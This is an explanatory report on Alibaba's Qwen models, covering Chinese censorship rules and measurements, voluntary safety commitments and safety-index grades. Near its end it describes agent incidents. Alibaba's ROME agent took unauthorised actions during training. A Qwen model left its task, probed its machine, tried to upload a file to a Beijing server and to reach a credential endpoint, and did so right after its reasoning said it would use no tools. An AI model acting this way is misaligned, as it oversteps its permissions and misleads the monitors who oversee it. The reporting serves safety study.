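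No regulator appears to have publicly penalised an Alibaba AI service under any of these rules. Alibaba may be complying with them, or officials may settle problems in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the CAC does not publish test scores or failed applications. Officials are unlikely to be reluctant to punish the company, since the market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its dominance of online shopping.

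### What the political rules do to Qwen's answers

Outsiders can measure one effect of the rules by asking Qwen about subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) covered such research on 2 October, reporting that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's protests in 2019. Several companies published figures within a few weeks of it.

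Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on 145 political questions in Chinese from an academic study. Another language model marked the answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions as censored, or 86.7 percent. Interpretic then edited the model's weights and repeated the test, and the count fell to 4. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) points out that Interpretic publishes the edited version, so a bad score for the original makes its own product look better. Interpretic has not named the judging model or said whether a person checked any of the judgments. It does warn that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

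Hirundo, an Israeli company that tests and repairs AI models, also releases an altered Qwen. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Hirundo found censorship, political bias or propaganda in nearly nine in ten of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive subjects. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, a Qwen model for programmers scored 46.6 percent, and 4 percent after the company retrained it. The wide gap between the two Qwen models is a reason to distrust any single figure for how censored Qwen is.

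The German developer Aleph Alpha used 967 hand-picked questions to test AI models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the six Chinese models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and firms that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it gains from the comparison too, but it published its method and sample answers for others to check.

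The exact rates are uncertain, and nobody outside Interpretic and Hirundo had replicated their tests by the start of November, but the overall direction of the results is not in much doubt. The academic study behind Interpretic's questions found that models from China refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors than other models. Models of every origin refused more in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than where the developer was based.

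In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), Anthony Ozerov of the testing company Vals AI put hundreds of questions to Qwen3.8-Max and other models in five languages. He found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the official position instead. Counting refusals would therefore now miss most of the rules' effect. The models endorsed official positions more in Chinese than in English, and less when he told them they were working for an American company or ran them as coding agents. Qwen3.8-Max ranks second among the 25 models in his chart of pro-China lean, behind an old DeepSeek model. His measure counts any agreement with an official position, even a correct one, so it measures political leaning more than falsehood. Some American and European models also occasionally repeated Chinese official narratives.

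The filing test may help explain the move away from refusals. Its list of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and a model fails if it refuses more than 5 percent of the questions. To pass, Alibaba therefore needs Qwen to answer questions about China in a way the regulator accepts, rather than refuse them.

Such answers are harder to spot than a refusal. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending China's approach to the internet. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies found the same pattern in other Chinese models. Its *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that Moonshot's Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, whichever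 country the question concerned.

Hirundo also looked for political effects in code. It had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks worked on 70 percent of the versions written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of those written for a Chinese one. Close to half of the versions written for a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong exposed every user's private data to anyone with a login, compared with about a third of those written for a neutral client.

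Hirundo tested only one model on one task, so its result doesn't establish a general pattern, which would be alarming. It chose the task, out of 11, that had shown the clearest gap, and picking the largest gap from a small sample tends to exaggerate it. Hirundo also says it cannot tell whether the difference was deliberate. The filing rules don't call for less secure code for foreigners, so this result is much weaker evidence about the rules than the political answers are.

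### The government's reasons and the critics' objection

The stated purposes of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Much of their content would be uncontroversial elsewhere. Many governments want to prevent chatbots from helping criminals, leaking personal data or discriminating, and labels on AI-generated content help people recognise fakes.

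There is also a reasonable case for testing models' knowledge of Chinese life. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) describes two widely used tests, CMMLU and C-Eval, built from real exam questions on subjects such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. A model trained mostly on English text might do badly on these. But the project distinguishes correcting a cultural bias from training a model to serve the party-state's political needs. It also notes that CMMLU has a security section with questions about American military strategy.

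The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders objects that the rules build propaganda and censorship into chatbots. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, it describes asking DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. The chatbot listed several scientists, then erased the whole answer as it began to name Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the peace prize. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, argues that the aim is to guide opinion on religion, culture and China's place in the world, as well as to hide forbidden subjects.

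The objection is strong where an answer is false. A rule against disinformation cannot justify a model that denies documented events, and Mills reports that a Qwen model denied the existence of Uyghur forced labour camps. Alibaba's safety claims are also harder to interpret because certification under the national standard covers both refusing to help terrorists and handling Tiananmen Square as officials wish, and a single pass mark does not show how well a model did on either.

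### Downloaded weights and services abroad

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and products that do not reach that public, and anoni.net found no provision on publishing a model's weights. Alibaba can therefore publish the weights of a new Qwen model without first filing it with the regulator, but anyone who uses them to run a public chatbot in mainland China is subject to the Measures. The Measures do not apply to a company in Berlin that runs Qwen for German customers, or to Alibaba when it serves only customers abroad.

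A downloaded model still keeps the effects of its training, but not the filters on Alibaba's own service. In 2024 ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that Tongyi Qianwen answered political questions differently on its Chinese site than on Hugging Face, where developers share models. However, when the research project SpeechMap tested the downloadable Qwen3 models in May 2025, it found broad censorship of criticism of China, which was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English and patchy in Finnish.

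People abroad can remove much of this, as Interpretic's and Hirundo's versions suggest, but not always all of it. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models leaned less towards China's positions but sometimes returned to them. Most users will never try to remove it, and they may not know that a product contains Qwen. The Psychological Defence Agency sees this as a gap in Europe's AI law. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) cited 40 million Qwen downloads by September 2024, and the total has since grown about 75-fold.

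The political line may also reach models that Alibaba did not make. Aleph Alpha found it in 17 percent of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model by the American chipmaker Nvidia, and attributed it to some 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those examples make up about 0.04 percent of Nvidia's training set, which had 9.3 million examples according to Jarvis AI. Such a small share could matter if the examples dealt with the subjects Aleph Alpha asked about, but testing this would require retraining the model without them.

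## The December 2024 safety commitments and Alibaba's record since

Alibaba has promised to test its models before publishing their weights, though Chinese law does not require it to. In December 2024, it and 16 other companies signed six voluntary promises called the AI Safety Commitments. The others included Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba's affiliate Ant.

### The alliance behind the commitments

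The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) launched the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the group of institutions that founded the alliance in October 2017, and the ministry guides the alliance's work. New America's *Translation* (2019) describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official" and reports that by 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, with Alibaba as one of the 29 vice-chairs of its council.

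Alibaba helps lead the alliance, so the alliance is unlikely to judge the company harshly, but the ministry's backing gives the promises some force. Scott Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Alibaba must now follow both sets of rules, and the 2024 commitments may also become law, so it has a practical reason to take them seriously.

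### The six commitments

Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and define "realistic safety risk baselines". It also promises to manage risks throughout a model's development and use, and to take suitable precautions when it publishes a model openly.

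The second commitment is to have red-teaming experts test every model before it is released or updated. Tests of large models should focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. This commitment does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a company could keep it by checking that its model reasons well and gives sound medical answers.

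Two commitments deal with ordinary information security. Companies promise to encrypt operational data, restrict who can see it, and detect data poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data to change how a model behaves. They also promise to attack their own infrastructure regularly to find weak points, and to have a plan for when something goes wrong.

The fifth commitment, transparency, requires companies to disclose their safety measures and explain a model's capabilities, limitations and risks. They may do this in model documentation or service agreements, and are not required to publish test results. The last commitment is to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and to share the findings.

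These "uncontrollable elements" are the document's closest reference to loss of control, and they appear only as a research topic. The alliance was more direct in a May 2019 draft pledge, where it asked companies to ensure that people could supervise an AI system and promptly take it over.

### The missing red line

The AI Safety Commitments resemble the Seoul Commitments, which AI developers made at an international summit in May 2024. Both commit developers to red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety. Singer found that some of the language is identical, and he thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. He sees the same habit in 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before joining the British-led Bletchley Declaration. In his view, China does this because ideas with Chinese roots last longer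 in its politics.

The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure than the Seoul Commitments, and a line on open-source models that suits companies like Alibaba. But it lacks the main Seoul commitments. Seoul signatories promise to publish a safety framework that defines when a severe risk becomes intolerable. In extreme cases, they also promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below their thresholds, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). A "realistic safety risk baseline" could be such a threshold, but the Chinese text has no rule for what a company should do when a model crosses it.

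Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines would have seemed too restrictive. A red line would also be especially demanding for Alibaba, because it would have to find a danger before publishing a model's weights.

Alibaba was not on the original Seoul list of 16 companies, nor on the British government's updated list of February 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company on the original list, and the update added MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba has invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax but had not itself made the promise they accepted. Its absence does not necessarily mean that it refused, although the organisers did approach Chinese companies before the summit.

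Companies that sign safety commitments have not always kept them. Z.ai and the French company Mistral both joined the Seoul Commitments, but neither had published a safety framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when a model nears a red line. Critics could identify those changes because the companies had put their pledges in writing. Alibaba has not published a safety framework, so critics have no comparable pledge to check its conduct against.

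### What the alliance and CAICT did next

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including details of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It planned to compile the best practices for the industry. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. This follow-up suggests the pledge was more than symbolic, but the commitments have no binding enforcement, and there appears to be no public account of what Alibaba sent.

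CAICT also runs safety tests, and the alliance helps recruit companies for them. In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes these as tests of models for coding and notes that CAICT left most of its reported results anonymous.

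At least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models received those ratings and only six came from other companies. The ratings are anonymous, so the totals do not show whether either of the two high-risk models was a Qwen model. Developers choosing a Qwen model therefore cannot use the results to tell which one to avoid.

CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026, with tests in June and July, and promised to publicise the results. Separately, Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for AI models to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Both are harms from present uses of AI, like most of what Chinese regulators already test for.

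### How often companies publish safety results

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had results at or before launch. For 813 it found no safety disclosure at all, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

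These totals combine all nine companies, so they do not give Alibaba's own rate. Alibaba probably accounts for a large part of the 857 because it releases so many Qwen models. If its record were much better than the others', the total would likely be higher than 31. The count also goes back well before the commitments, and a low percentage can exaggerate the problem if many of the releases were minor variants of already-tested models.

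Alibaba almost certainly tests its models even when it doesn't publish the results, because it could not get a public chatbot through China's filing process without testing. The commitments require testing but not publication, so leaving the results unpublished does not break them.

But private tests are much less useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hospital or bank that runs its own copy of Qwen needs to know how the model fails, and Alibaba is in the best position to tell it. Twenty-two of the 31 results also came after launch, when people could already have downloaded the model.

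Alibaba discloses little about its training data either. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires data. The technical report for Qwen3 describes the size and contents of the model's dataset, 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, but not how Alibaba acquired it. Without knowing where the data came from, outsiders have little chance of checking whether Alibaba keeps its promise to guard against data poisoning.

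### Alibaba's grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, grouped into six subjects. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the subjects they knew. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

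| Subject | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Highest grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Alibaba an overall score of 0.98 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and ranked it last of eight companies. The following July, Alibaba scored 0.87 but ranked sixth of nine, because two rivals fell below it and Mistral, a new entrant, came last. The drop in Alibaba's score is too small to mean much, since the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer in between.

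The F for risk assessment is the most serious grade for a company that publishes weights. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The institute's grading sheets for Qwen 3.5 Max, the Alibaba model it examined, have "Not Mentioned" under biological and chemical risk and under cybersecurity. For comparison, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe one of its models for help with known weapons.

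An F therefore means that the reviewers found almost nothing to grade. It does not show that Qwen is dangerous, and the institute concedes that it can hardly distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba left the reviewers with even less evidence by not answering a 35-question survey that the institute sent in April. Z.ai did answer and scored 0.88 to Alibaba's 0.87, so a reply would probably not have changed Alibaba's grade much unless the company had something substantial to report.

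The index also rewards positions that Alibaba may reasonably reject. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Alibaba's chief executive wants to build superintelligence, so the company was not going to endorse that call. But this is one of 37 indicators, and it cannot explain an F in a different subject.

A better defence is that Chinese companies deal with safety through the state, but complying with Chinese law does not replace testing for frontier risks. The institute noted that a shortage of voluntary promises may partly reflect a different system, and gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for that reason. According to the summary, no binding national rule in China addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. National guidance recommends that developers regularly test for loss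 of control, but Alibaba can ignore it without penalty.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and seldom as a research priority of their own. Several people there blamed American limits on chip exports, which they said leave less computing power for testing. This is a weak excuse for Alibaba, though it may be true of a small start-up. Alibaba had enough computing power to train Qwen3.8-Max and could have used a small part of it to test what the model can do.

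### What the reviewers praised

Alibaba got a C- for current harms, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C, and well ahead of Meta and xAI. This grade is based heavily on how models perform in outside safety tests, so it depends less on what a company chooses to publish. Reviewers called Alibaba's results "stronger than expected". They also liked its openness about how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour, its dedicated safety staff, and its combination of safety training with separate filters.

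The institute gave Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek the same advice word for word, so its advice to Alibaba is less informative than its grades. It recommended that all three publish a safety framework, do more safety research of their own and set up a whistleblowing policy. One reviewer called leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity".

Reviewers supported the advice on whistleblowers by citing documented retaliation against an Alibaba employee who reported a sexual assault. The case did not involve AI, but employees who have seen a colleague punished for speaking up are less likely to do so themselves. This matters for AI safety because when a company keeps its test results private, its staff are the people most likely to know about a dangerous result.

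Reviewers found little evidence that Alibaba engages with existential safety, but its researchers have done some relevant work. In January 2025 a DAMO Academy team published *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Concordia AI summarised. The team studied how people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are, using a weak model in place of the people. Two strong models debate, and the weak model learns from their arguments to give a stronger model more useful feedback. The method helped most when several small models supervised together.

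This is the kind of research the sixth commitment calls for, though the paper came out only a month after Alibaba signed, so the team must have begun earlier. The paper is also far from a plan, since Alibaba has not explained how it would use such a method on its own flagship models.

### Agents that did things nobody asked for

Alibaba researchers provided more direct evidence about control when they disclosed that ROME, an agent they were training, had taken actions nobody had authorised. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were probably referring to this when they noted an Alibaba incident involving "agentic behaviors without permission", and they credited the company with handling it properly.

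Alibaba also deserves credit for disclosing the incident, because outsiders cannot watch a training run. The incident also exposes a gap in the second commitment, which promises tests before release. Those tests come too late to prevent damage an agent might do during training.

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model Alibaba had released in August, had tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage site in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a Microsoft test for agents that work as security analysts. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings, attempted the upload and checked whether it had worked. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file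 to Beijing*, reports that Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model did the task correctly when Cohere ran the same prompt again. But agents make many calls, and Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million calls a week could see up to 100 such attempts.

Cohere then tried to find the trigger by giving the model the start of its own command to continue. In 23 to 36 percent of the continuations, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys, which Cohere interprets as an attempt to steal credentials. These rates aren't comparable to the one in 100,000 figure, because Cohere supplied the suspicious beginning and so didn't measure how often the model starts such a command itself. They show only how the model tends to continue one.

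Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour is left over from training or a deliberate way of contacting China. The first explanation seems likelier. Alibaba's training data may well have included many commands that upload files to its own cloud, and a test string would be of little use for spying. Cohere also sells models that compete with Qwen. Its co-founder Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models in general "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", but that is a broad claim to base on a rare event in one model.

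Even if the innocent explanation is correct, there is still a safety problem. The model ignored its task and tried to send something out of the machine just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Someone monitoring that reasoning would have been reassured just before the attempt. Only the sandbox stopped the upload. Alibaba's own OpenSandbox offers the same kind of protection, but using it is optional.

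Hirundo found that a Qwen coding model wrote less secure programs for some clients, which raises a similar question about the cause. Anyone can repeat these tests because the models are open, but only Alibaba can search the full training data. Finding an address for the Beijing storage site in that data would be strong evidence that the model had simply learned the behavior from it.
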